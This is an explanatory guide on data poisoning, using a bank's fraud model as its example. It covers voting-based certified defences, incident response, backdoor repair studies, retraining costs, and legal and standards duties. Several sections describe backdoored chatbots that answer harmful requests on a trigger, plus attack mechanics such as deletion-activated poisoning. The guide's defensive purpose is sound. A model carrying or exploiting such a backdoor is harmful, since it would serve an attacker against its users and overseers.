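Altering a record counts as two changes, because the altered version may have a different hash and move to another partition. If W is the number of votes for the winning answer and S is the number for the runner-up, the answer is safe against k altered records whenever:

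4k < W − S

In the example, the answer is safe against up to 19 altered records. If the bank assigns payments to partitions by something the attacker can't alter, such as a transaction number, each altered record affects only one model. The condition then becomes 2k < W − S, and the answer is safe against up to 39 altered records.

The guarantee covers each answer separately, and a wider voting margin makes it stronger. It means only that poisoning hasn't changed the answer, which may still be wrong. It also requires training to be repeatable, with a fixed order and fixed random seeds. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee extends to backdoors as long as the trigger wouldn't work without poisoned training data.

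The main cost is accuracy, because each model sees only a small part of the data. These are Levine and Feizi's results, where the last column gives the number of changes that at least half of the test images could withstand:

| Dataset | Attack | Partitions | Accuracy | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Added or deleted images | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Added or deleted images | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
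| CIFAR-10 photographs | Added or deleted images | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Changed labels only | 1,000 | 89.02% | 392 |

For comparison, the ordinary CIFAR-10 model in the spectral signatures experiments was about 93% accurate, though it had a different design. Training all 50 models took about 75 minutes in total on one graphics processor, and a team can train them in parallel. But the team also has to run all 50 for each classification.

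The result in the last row is much better because it assumes that the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn general features from all the images and use the labels from its own partition. This is like an intruder who can edit the bank's fraud labels but not the payments.

Later work has improved the method. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each partition to train several models instead of one. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses information from inside the models to calculate how well the vote would withstand the worst possible set of false labels.

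Voting can also work for text, with the models voting on each token. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) manipulated 10% of the data used to train a language model with 1 billion parameters. For one target, a single model showed the planted behaviour 35.7% of the time, while a group of 20 models showed it 1.49% of the time. This is far better than the mathematical guarantee, which assumes the worst possible attack. Running 20 copies of a much larger model would be too expensive for most teams.

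The bank would have two difficulties. First, frauds are rare, so if it divided its 6,000 compromised cards among 101 partitions, each model would learn from only about 60 of them. Second, once the team joins the merchant file to the payments, one false entry for a large merchant appears in thousands of rows across every partition, and the guarantee no longer holds. The bank could confine a false entry to one model by assigning payments to partitions by merchant. However, a fraudster who paid many merchants from one account could then affect many models, so the bank has to decide which attacker is the greater concern.

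## What should be done when a bad dataset has already been used?

A team that discovers bad data in use should block it immediately but shouldn't delete it, because the bad records are the best evidence of what the attacker wanted. The team can wait to choose a repair until it knows which records were bad and which models were trained on them.

### An altered merchant file

Suppose the merchant-data supplier phones the bank in June to report that an intruder changed entries in the March delivery. The bank trained its current fraud model on that delivery in April.

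The data engineer blocks the March delivery and every table made from it so that no training job can load them. Deciding what to do with the model in service is harder, because switching it off would let through all the fraud it now catches, which could cost the bank more than the backdoor would. The best stopgap is usually the last version trained before March, with hand-written rules to catch newer kinds of fraud. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends deployment tools that can restore an earlier version, and the bank should practise using them before an incident.

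Before anyone cleans up, the security engineer copies the delivered data, its manifest, the joined tables, the training settings, the logs and the model to storage that nobody can edit, and records a hash and timestamp for each. The engineer also turns off automatic log deletion and asks the supplier to do the same. Investigators may work out the trigger later and will need the poisoned model to confirm it.

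The bank's lineage records should list everything made from the delivery, including test sets and augmented copies. The list should also include any training data that an affected model generated, and any model that started from an affected model's parameters, because it inherits what that model learned. Searching for the file's hash will find exact copies on laptops and shared drives, but not copies that someone has filtered or saved in another format, so the security engineer should also search for a few merchant identifiers that appear only in that delivery.

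The bank can find which entries changed by comparing the March file with February's and with a corrected one from the supplier. If the intruder erased complaints about 300 merchants, the bank can run every payment to those merchants since April through both the current model and the earlier one. Investigators then re-examine the payments for which the two models' results differ. They may uncover fraud that has already succeeded and learn who gained from it.

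If the intruder could have reached the supplier's signing key, the supplier has to replace it, because otherwise the intruder could sign the "corrected" file too. The bank changes its password for the supplier's download site. If anyone opened the file on a computer other than the isolated machine, the bank also replaces every credential on that computer, in case the file contained hostile code.

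On the first day, the bank should tell the model's owner, the fraud investigators and every other team that used the file. It should also share its findings with the supplier, whose other customers may have the same false entries. Legal staff decide whether the bank must also tell regulators or its own customers.

### An exposed training copy

Suppose a colleague discovers that a link to a project folder works for anyone on the internet. The folder holds a copy of the data scientist's extract, with the payment histories of 20,000 cards.

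The security engineer disables the link within minutes but leaves the folder in place. Deleting it would destroy evidence of what it held and who had permission to open it, and wouldn't remove any copies strangers had already downloaded.

The access logs are the most urgent evidence to collect because storage systems often keep them only for a limited time. If the link worked for a year and the logs cover the last 30 days, the bank can't rule out a download in the other eleven months and should plan as if one had happened.

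The bank also needs to know whether visitors could change the files, as they could through Microsoft's exposed link. If so, the data may have been poisoned as well as leaked, and the bank would compare each file with its recorded hash and treat any that don't match like the altered merchant file. If visitors could only read the files, the leak hasn't changed the model, and retraining it would not help the customers affected.

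Tracing in this case mostly means identifying the people affected. The bank counts the customers in the extract and lists which of their details it contained. It also checks the folder for saved notebook results, backups and model files that contain training records. If the folder also held the table that links card tokens to customers, the tokens gave no protection, because anyone who could open the folder could match them to customers.

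The bank revokes any passwords or keys in the folder, then looks for signs that a stranger used them. It should also generate new card tokens for future extracts, so that nobody can join those extracts to the exposed one.

The data's owner and the bank's privacy staff should hear about the leak within the hour, because legal deadlines may already be running. Whoever found the link should write down when they found it. If the bank has to notify customers, it should tell them which details were exposed, because they need different advice for a leaked spending history than for a leaked card number.

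### Choices for an affected model

| Choice | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model | Its mistakes could do serious harm and nothing safe can replace it | The organisation loses everything the model did well |
| Return to an earlier version | A version exists from before the first bad delivery | It misses newer patterns, and the tampering may have started earlier than anyone thinks |
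| Retrain without the data | The team can remove the whole bad source | Cost, and any poison the team missed goes back in |
| Fine-tune on clean data | The poison made the model generally worse | Backdoors often survive |
| Prune, by removing or weakening selected parameters | The team has the model but not its training data | It can miss the backdoor or damage the model |
| Apply unlearning, which is training meant to remove the influence of chosen data | The team knows the bad records but can't afford to retrain | No method has reliably matched retraining |

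### Evidence on fine-tuning and pruning

Two recent studies tested repairs on chatbots with a backdoor that made them answer harmful requests. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested four attacks on five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 712 harmful requests. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) compared repairs against three attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, using 99 requests. The table shows how often the attacks still worked after the repairs.

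| Repair | Average over five models (Li and colleagues) | Range over three attacks (Iwahana and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 78–93% |
| Ordinary pruning | 30% | 71–92% |
| Fine-tuning on safe answers | 23% | 24–88% |
| The study's own method | 3% | 1–7% |

The results of fine-tuning varied widely around the average. After fine-tuning, the attack still succeeded about 1% of the time on one model and 54% on another, so a team can't assume that a repair that worked on one model will work on the next.

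Li and colleagues' method searches for strings that trigger the hidden behaviour, finds the internal units that respond to them, and weakens about 0.1% of the model's units. Iwahana and colleagues plant a second backdoor with a trigger they choose, then train the model to ignore that trigger. Backdoors with the same purpose change the model's internal activity in similar ways, so removing the second one also weakens the original.

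Both methods are promising, but they depend on knowing what the backdoor does. A bank that has just learned that some entries were altered may not know what the attacker intended. When Iwahana and colleagues planted a second backdoor with a different purpose, it didn't reliably remove the original. They also didn't test the defence against attackers who knew about it.

Pruning a model to remove a backdoor can make the model worse. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) retested several repairs on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. One pruning method cut the attack success rate from 84% to 44% on one Llama model but raised it from 64% to 98% on another. After pruning, the second model also answered 88% of harmful requests without the trigger, up from 4%. Reese and colleagues describe tests on image classifiers in which simple pruning left models that had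 never had a backdoor with only 51% accuracy.

The best pruning method also depends on the trigger, which the team usually doesn't know. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) compared six strategies and found that one worked best against triggers based on sentence structure, while two others did better against triggers based on writing style.

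A repair may also fail because it changes the wrong part of the model. The 2026 retests included a backdoor in the embedding layer, which turns each token into numbers before the rest of the model processes it. A repair that adjusted only later layers removed this backdoor in one of six cases. In three of the others, the attack still worked at least 99.8% of the time.

### Evidence on unlearning

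Unlearning would be ideal for a team that knows exactly which records were bad. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods, giving each one every poisoned example and up to a tenth of the computing used for the original training. No method matched retraining across different attacks. The models tested were small, consisting of an image classifier and a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters.

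Sabotage was easier to undo than targeted poisoning. With 750 poisoned images, the image classifier's accuracy was 81.67%. Further training on the clean images raised it to 87.71%, close to the 89.24% that full retraining achieved. The same treatment usually failed against targeted errors. In a simplified model, the parameter change needed to undo the poison was almost at right angles to the changes that clean data produced. This would explain why more clean data helps so little, since it barely moves the parameters in the direction needed.

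A team rarely knows all the bad records. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, altered 1% of the training images for several image classifiers, then retrained without the altered images they treated as identified. Even removing 80% of the altered images, which leaves about 100 of the original 500 on CIFAR-10, was not enough. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, likewise warn that retraining restores the trigger if unidentified poison remains.

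Selective synaptic dampening, which weakens the parameters that the identified poison influenced most, did better in the tests by Goel and colleagues. It removed a simple backdoor when only 10% of the poisoned images were known, but it reduced overall accuracy and failed completely when the attacker had swapped labels between two classes. Schoepf and Foster's improved version cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. The original method's successes were all on image classifiers, so they provide little evidence about language models.

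Another method, selective amnesia, trains the model on clean examples with random labels until it forgets both its normal task and the backdoor, then reteaches the normal task with a small set of correct labels. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger. Reese and colleagues report good results on image and language tasks, though their summary gives no figures. The method might suit a classifier like the bank's, but a chatbot gives open-ended answers, so there is no short list of labels to randomize.

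Removing only some of the bad records can activate an attack. In *Hidden Poison*, the attacker adds two sets of examples that largely cancel each other out, then asks for one set to be deleted. Once the model is updated without that set, it misclassifies the attacker's chosen image. The experiments used small image datasets, but any team that deletes records on request should retest its model afterwards.

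### Testing a repaired model

The TrojAI programme scored repairs by fidelity, which combines how much of the attack a repair removes with how much accuracy it preserves. If A is the attack success rate and C is the accuracy on clean data:

fidelity = (A before − A after) / A before × (C after / C before)

A repair that cuts attack success from 80% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81% scores 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, where 0.75 is A, the proportional drop in attack success, and 0.9 is the proportion of accuracy kept. But a team can't calculate A without knowing the trigger, and accuracy alone can be misleading. In the retests of the embedding-layer backdoor, one model's accuracy rose from 96% to 96.5% after the repair, while the attack still worked every time.

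Trying every possible trigger is rarely practical. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 127 trillion three-token triggers. At 1,000 tests a second, testing them all would take about 4,000 years. The bank's model has fewer inputs, and the bank could test every amount up to £1,000, to the penny, with 100,000 trials per payment. But those trials would miss a trigger that combined the amount with a merchant and a time of day.

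A search can succeed without finding the original trigger. Li and colleagues found meaningless strings that set off their backdoors about as often as the real triggers did. However, they set the search threshold at 90% of the original trigger's success rate, which a real defender wouldn't know. Because substitutes exist, a model can also stop responding to one trigger and still respond to another.

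Even a test that uses the right trigger can miss a surviving backdoor. If a repaired model passes all 99 attempts, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That rate would be enough for a fraudster who can try hundreds of payments. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal remains an unsolved problem and that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean.

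### When retraining is worth its cost

Retraining is the best repair if the team can exclude the whole suspect source. The bank should drop the entire March delivery, even if the supplier provides a list of altered entries, because the list may be incomplete. It can retrain on an earlier delivery that it has rechecked, or without the merchant columns.

A rough calculation can help with the decision. Let p be the chance that a usable backdoor remains after a cheaper repair, q the chance that one remains after retraining, and L the loss if an attacker uses it. On cost alone, retraining is worthwhile if its extra cost is less than:

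(p − q) × L

If the bank estimates p at 25%, q at 2% and L at £400,000, retraining is worth up to £92,000. Retraining and retesting a fraud classifier might cost £15,000, so the bank should do it. These probabilities are guesses. The attack success rates in the studies above can't replace them, because those rates measure how often a known backdoor works, not the chance that one remains.

A team that fine-tuned a downloaded language model can usually start again from the original download, provided that download is sound. Pre-training a large model again could cost millions. If the developer can't justify that cost, it should withdraw the model from work where a backdoor could do serious harm, or restrict what the model can do. A backdoor that makes a model write hostile commands is much less dangerous if the model has no permission to run them.

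### Records needed beforehand

| Record | What the team can't do without it |
|---|---|
| An untouched copy of each delivery, with its hash | Find out which entries changed |
| Lineage from each delivery to every table and model | List the affected models |
| Earlier models, with hashes and training dates | Return to a version from before the tampering |
| Training code, settings and random seeds | Retrain without the bad data and make a fair comparison |
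| Access logs, kept for longer than a leak might go unnoticed | Tell who read or changed the data |
| A list of credentials and where each one is stored | Replace all the exposed ones |
| Names and phone numbers for data owners, suppliers and privacy staff | Tell the right people quickly |

The team should keep these records where an intruder in the development environment can't edit them. The OWASP AI Exchange also recommends saving a hash or fingerprint of each approved model and checking it before every deployment. This check would reveal whether someone had swapped the earlier version that the bank plans to restore.

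A short drill will show whether the records are good enough. Someone picks an old data delivery at random and asks the team to name every model trained on it, find the most recent model that wasn't trained on it, and deploy that model on a test machine. If this takes a week, then in a real incident the bank would have to run a suspect model for a week or do without one.

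## Who is answerable under laws, standards and contracts?

Most legal duties to protect data fall on organisations, not on the people who work for them, so the data scientist answers mainly to the bank. If the altered merchant file lets through £400,000 of fraud, regulators and customers will normally pursue the bank, which may then pursue its supplier.

| Kind of rule | Example | Whom it binds | What can follow from ignoring it |
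|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Data-protection law, the EU AI Act | Mostly organisations | Fines, compensation, orders to stop |
| Voluntary standard | ISO 27001, ETSI EN 304 223 | Organisations that adopt it | Loss of a certificate or a customer |
| Government advice | The NSA guidance | Nobody directly | No penalty in itself |
| Contract | Supplier agreement, employment contract | Whoever signed it | Damages, termination, dismissal |

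These categories overlap. A voluntary standard becomes binding once a contract requires it, and a court deciding whether a bank's security was reasonable may consider advice that the bank ignored.

### How a duty reaches a data scientist

Data-protection law requires the bank to keep customers' records secure. The bank turns this duty into a policy, such as opening outside files only in the quarantine area, and a manager assigns the tasks. Employment contracts normally require staff to follow such policies, so a data scientist who ignores one risks a warning or dismissal. If the bank never wrote the policy, or never told the data scientist about it, it will find it hard to blame anyone else.

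Some rules apply to individuals directly. Britain's financial regulators require nearly all bank staff to act with due skill, care and diligence, and can fine people who don't. Professional bodies have their own codes. The Association for Computing Machinery, for example, tells its members to build secure and usable systems, but its code doesn't bind anyone else.

Criminal law also applies to individuals. Under the UK's Data Protection Act 2018, it is an offence to knowingly or recklessly obtain or keep personal data without the consent of the organisation that controls it. Re-identifying people in de-identified data without consent is a separate offence. A data scientist who wants to test whether card tokens can be matched to real customers should get written permission first.

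An employee can be answerable for a data leak when the employer is not, as a case about the supermarket chain Morrisons shows. Morrisons gave an internal auditor its payroll data to pass to an outside firm. He kept a copy, published the details of nearly 100,000 colleagues in 2014, and went to prison. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Morrisons was not liable for what he did, because he was pursuing a grudge and not doing his job. The ruling may offer less protection to an employer whose data scientist carelessly leaks records while doing ordinary work.

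### Data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when an organisation handles information about identifiable people, and Britain has kept its own version. These rules still cover the bank's extract after card numbers are replaced with tokens, because the bank can link the tokens to customers.

Minimisation means using only the personal data that a stated purpose requires, so the narrow internal request described earlier is a legal matter as well as a sensible precaution. The security duty requires protection appropriate to the risk. The GDPR names encryption, pseudonymisation and regular testing as possible measures but sets no fixed list, so the bank has to be able to explain its choices.

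An organisation must report a personal data breach to its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must usually tell those people too. A contractor that handles personal data on the organisation's behalf must alert the organisation of any breach without undue delay.

The definition of a breach covers unauthorised alteration as well as disclosure. If an intruder changes fraud labels on customers' payments, the bank may have to report it even though no data has leaked. A team that thinks of breaches only as leaks could easily miss the reporting deadline.

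Fines for failing to secure data or report breaches can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limits are twice as high for breaking the basic principles, which include data minimisation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the reporting deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches. Organisations under EU law should check which deadline is in force before they write an incident plan.

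### The EU AI Act

Articles 10 and 15 of the AI Act set rules for the data and security of "high-risk" AI systems. These are either systems for listed uses, such as biometrics, education, employment and border control, or AI built into regulated products. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* gives lifts and toys as examples of such products.

The bank's fraud model is probably outside both groups. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026), but the Act makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. If the bank used the same payments to train a credit-scoring model for customers in the EU, the two articles could apply, and a false fraud label could lead the bank to refuse someone a loan.

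Article 10 covers training, validation and test data. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, the developer's data governance must cover:

- how it collected the data, where the data came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection
- preparation, including labelling, cleaning and combining
- what the developer assumes the data measures
- possible biases, and gaps that would prevent compliance

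Article 10 requires that the data suit the system's purpose, adequately represent the people the system will be used on, and be as complete and accurate as possible. The Commission's summary omits "as possible" and describes the data as free of errors, although no large dataset is free of them. Article 10 doesn't mention attackers, but a good provenance record would provide much of the evidence the article requires.

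Article 15 of the EU AI Act calls for measures, where appropriate, to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" poisoning attacks on training data and pre-trained components. It does not name a method or set an acceptable level of risk. Since no detector reliably finds poisoned data when it is rare, a developer will probably have to combine source checks, access controls, testing and recovery plans.

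The article's general requirement covers attacks by "unauthorised third parties", which may not include a bribed investigator with valid access. The wording on poisoning has no such limit, so a developer would be unwise to ignore insiders.

The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed these rules. They now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The reasons given in the amending regulation are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

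A system already in use on the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A bank that retrains its credit model every month should take legal advice on whether retraining counts as a significant change.

The amendments reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also include a new Article 4a, which lets developers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must pseudonymise the data, control and document access, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. These conditions also apply to systems that are not high-risk, so they would apply if the bank tested whether its fraud model wrongly flags one ethnic group more often than others.

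The developer of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with whoever supplies its models, tools, services or components, setting out the information and help the developer needs to comply. The amendments made breaches of this rule punishable by fines. The rule doesn't name datasets. It plainly covers a labelling contractor, who provides a service, but it is less clear whether it covers a company that sells a finished dataset, so the developer should put the same terms in that contract. Free and open-source suppliers are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model.

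A high-risk system counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets certain conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products.

### Disclosing training data is a separate duty

Since August 2025 the EU has required developers of new general-purpose models, such as large language models, to publish a summary of their training content. California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a description of their datasets, including the sources, whether the data includes personal or copyrighted material, and how they cleaned it.

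These disclosure rules let outsiders see what data a developer used. They don't require the developer to show that nobody tampered with the data, so an accurate summary can describe a poisoned dataset. Disclosure may also help attackers slightly. The EU's template requires most developers to list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, measured by amount of content, and an attacker could search that list for domains about to expire and take them over. Developers can't withhold the list, so the better defence is to hash the content when they collect it.

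### The 2025 guidance from four countries

The NSA's joint guidance of May 2025 is voluntary. It covers three risks. The data supply chain is a concern at every stage from planning onwards, and maliciously modified data is a concern from collection onwards. Data drift matters once the model is in use, when the data it receives can gradually stop resembling its training data.

The guidance addresses its ten practices to the owners of AI systems. The last column below is one way the bank could divide them:

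| Practice | What it involves | Who would lead |
|---|---|---|
| Use reliable sources and track provenance | Prefer authoritative sources and log the data's path through the system | Data scientist |
| Verify integrity | Check hashes after storage and transfer | Data engineer |
| Sign data and revisions | Use signatures designed to withstand quantum computers | Data engineer |
| Use trusted infrastructure | Verify every access request, even from inside the network | Security engineer |
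| Classify data and control access | Match the protection to the sensitivity | Data owner |
| Encrypt data | Cover storage, transfer and processing | Security engineer |
| Store data securely | Use devices that meet a US federal standard for cryptography | Security engineer |
| Protect privacy | Mask identities, add noise, or train without pooling the data | Data scientist |
| Delete data securely | Erase drives before reusing or discarding them | Security engineer |
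| Reassess risks | Repeat the assessment as threats change | Model's owner |

A data scientist would lead on only two of the ten. Most of the others require control over storage, networks or keys, which few data scientists have.

The bank should keep suspicious data out of the training store but hold a sealed copy elsewhere as evidence, even though the guidance advises organisations not to store such data.

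### The UK code and ETSI EN 304 223

In January 2025 the UK government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI. ETSI, a European standards body, developed it into a technical specification and then a European standard, EN 304 223. Both the code and the standard have 13 principles and assign duties by role.

Developers, who create or adapt a model, must keep an audit trail and separate their development environments from live systems. If they use public training data, they must record where and when they obtained it, because they may discover poisoning only after training, if at all. System operators run the finished system and monitor its behaviour. Data custodians control who may use the data and protect its integrity. A custodian inside the developer's organisation should help decide what data the system needs, and custodians also take part in its disposal.

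These roles usually belong to organisations, and one organisation can hold all three. The bank develops and operates its fraud model, and the manager who owns the payment records is the obvious custodian. However, a data scientist who copies an extract into a folder and decides who can open it is acting as custodian of that copy, perhaps without realising it. The bank should either name that person as custodian or prevent data scientists from changing the folder's permissions.

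### NIST's unfinished work

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, which federal agencies must use and many companies adopt voluntarily. NIST is preparing "overlays" that select and adapt those controls for AI, including for training and test data. The project page is titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) because an executive order of September 2026 tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new name doesn't limit the project to unusually powerful systems.

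The overlay closest to the bank's needs covers using and fine-tuning predictive AI. In January 2026 it was only an annotated outline, and NIST's project page, updated in October, listed nothing later. According to the January outline, NIST also plans a separate volume of controls for AI developers.

In November 2026 NIST published a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, which classifies attacks and defences and standardises the terms for them. It covers data poisoning, but NIST (2026) describes the focus as attacks on AI agents. Comments are open until 18 December. The draft should help people in different organisations use the same terms, but a list of attacks doesn't include instructions for a data scientist's daily work.

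A separate draft, the Cyber AI Profile, comes closer to assigning responsibility. According to the National Law Review, it emphasises leadership accountability and extends supplier checks to cover the provenance and integrity of data.

### Gaps in the ISO standards

A customer may ask whether the bank or its supplier has an ISO certificate. The OWASP AI Exchange compares ISO standards with the controls that AI systems need and finds two relevant gaps.

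ISO 27002's supplier controls cover most of what an organisation needs when buying software, but they don't cover data provenance, meaning where data came from. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, mentions provenance only briefly and refers to ISO/IEC 5181, which the Exchange lists as still in development. The Exchange expects 5181 to fill the gap only if it covers all sensitive data, not just personal data.

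The other gap is that the ISO/IEC 5259 series, which covers data quality for machine learning, contains no methods for detecting deliberate tampering. Ordinary quality checks catch an attacker who breaks a rule, for example by entering a negative payment, but not one who gives a plausible payment a false label. The Exchange finds the same weakness in ISO/IEC 42001.

ISO 27001 doesn't explicitly cover development environments, so it protects training data only if the organisation has listed that data as an asset. A customer should therefore ask to see what a supplier's certificate covers, because a valid one could exclude the machines on which staff edit the data.

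### Should whoever chooses the data own the risk?

People who work on AI security disagree about how much to expect of data scientists. One argument for making them responsible is that they have the relevant knowledge. The bank's data scientist knows why the fraud model needs complaint histories and which odd values would matter, and is often the only person involved when the first file arrives. A second argument is that responsibility affects which data they choose. Someone who gets credit for a more accurate model but no blame for a bad source has a reason to take the convenient dataset. The NSA's rule that the acquirer must secure data from the moment of ingestion fits this view.

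The opposing argument is that vigilance protects poorly against rare, well-hidden attacks. In the code experiment described earlier, people recognised fewer than one in twenty poisoned examples, and a strict policy would not have helped them recognise more. A safe default protects even people who have never heard of the threat. When Hugging Face's library stopped running dataset scripts, it removed the risk from those scripts for all users of the new version.

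The limited evidence on training supports this second view. *Adversarial Machine Learning: Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with staff at 28 organisations, 25 of which lacked the tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers for *"Security is not my field, I'm a stats major"* (2023). They found too little teaching of security, difficulty in judging the risk, and employers whose goals favoured other work. In the survey by Boenisch and colleagues, 24% of practitioners had heard of none of the common attacks. Together, these findings suggest a shortage of knowledge. But the studies are small and several years old, and none shows what share of today's data scientists have had security training.

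The law does little to close that gap. The amended AI Act requires organisations to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The UK code is more specific and calls for AI security training suited to each person's role.

Training would not settle the argument, because Mink and colleagues also found obstacles that training can't remove. An analyst who understands data poisoning still can't check a supplier's file if the project plan allows no time for it.

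Specialist teams and default settings have limits too. No default setting can check whether a merchant had 40 complaints, or whether the model needs the complaints column. Specialists also make mistakes. Microsoft's scanner found the link that exposed 38 terabytes of data, but the company's process dismissed the warning. If a central team takes two weeks to approve a file, some analysts will open it on their laptops.

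The most defensible arrangement is to hold data scientists answerable for their choices but not for detecting every attack. They should choose sources honestly, use the approved process and report anything odd. The security team should be answerable for making that process safe and quick, and a senior manager for accepting the remaining risk. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work, so organisations don't yet have an agreed division of responsibility to follow.

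In a particular case, the bank can ask whether the person had the knowledge, time and authority to prevent the harm. Suppose the data scientist opens the merchant file on a laptop. If they knew the rule and could have had an isolated machine within ten minutes, the fault is largely theirs. If the bank had no such machine and the deadline was the next morning, the fault lies with whoever set those conditions. If the file passed every check despite containing 300 well-disguised false entries, there may be nobody at the bank to blame. The loss then falls on the bank or the supplier, depending on their contract.
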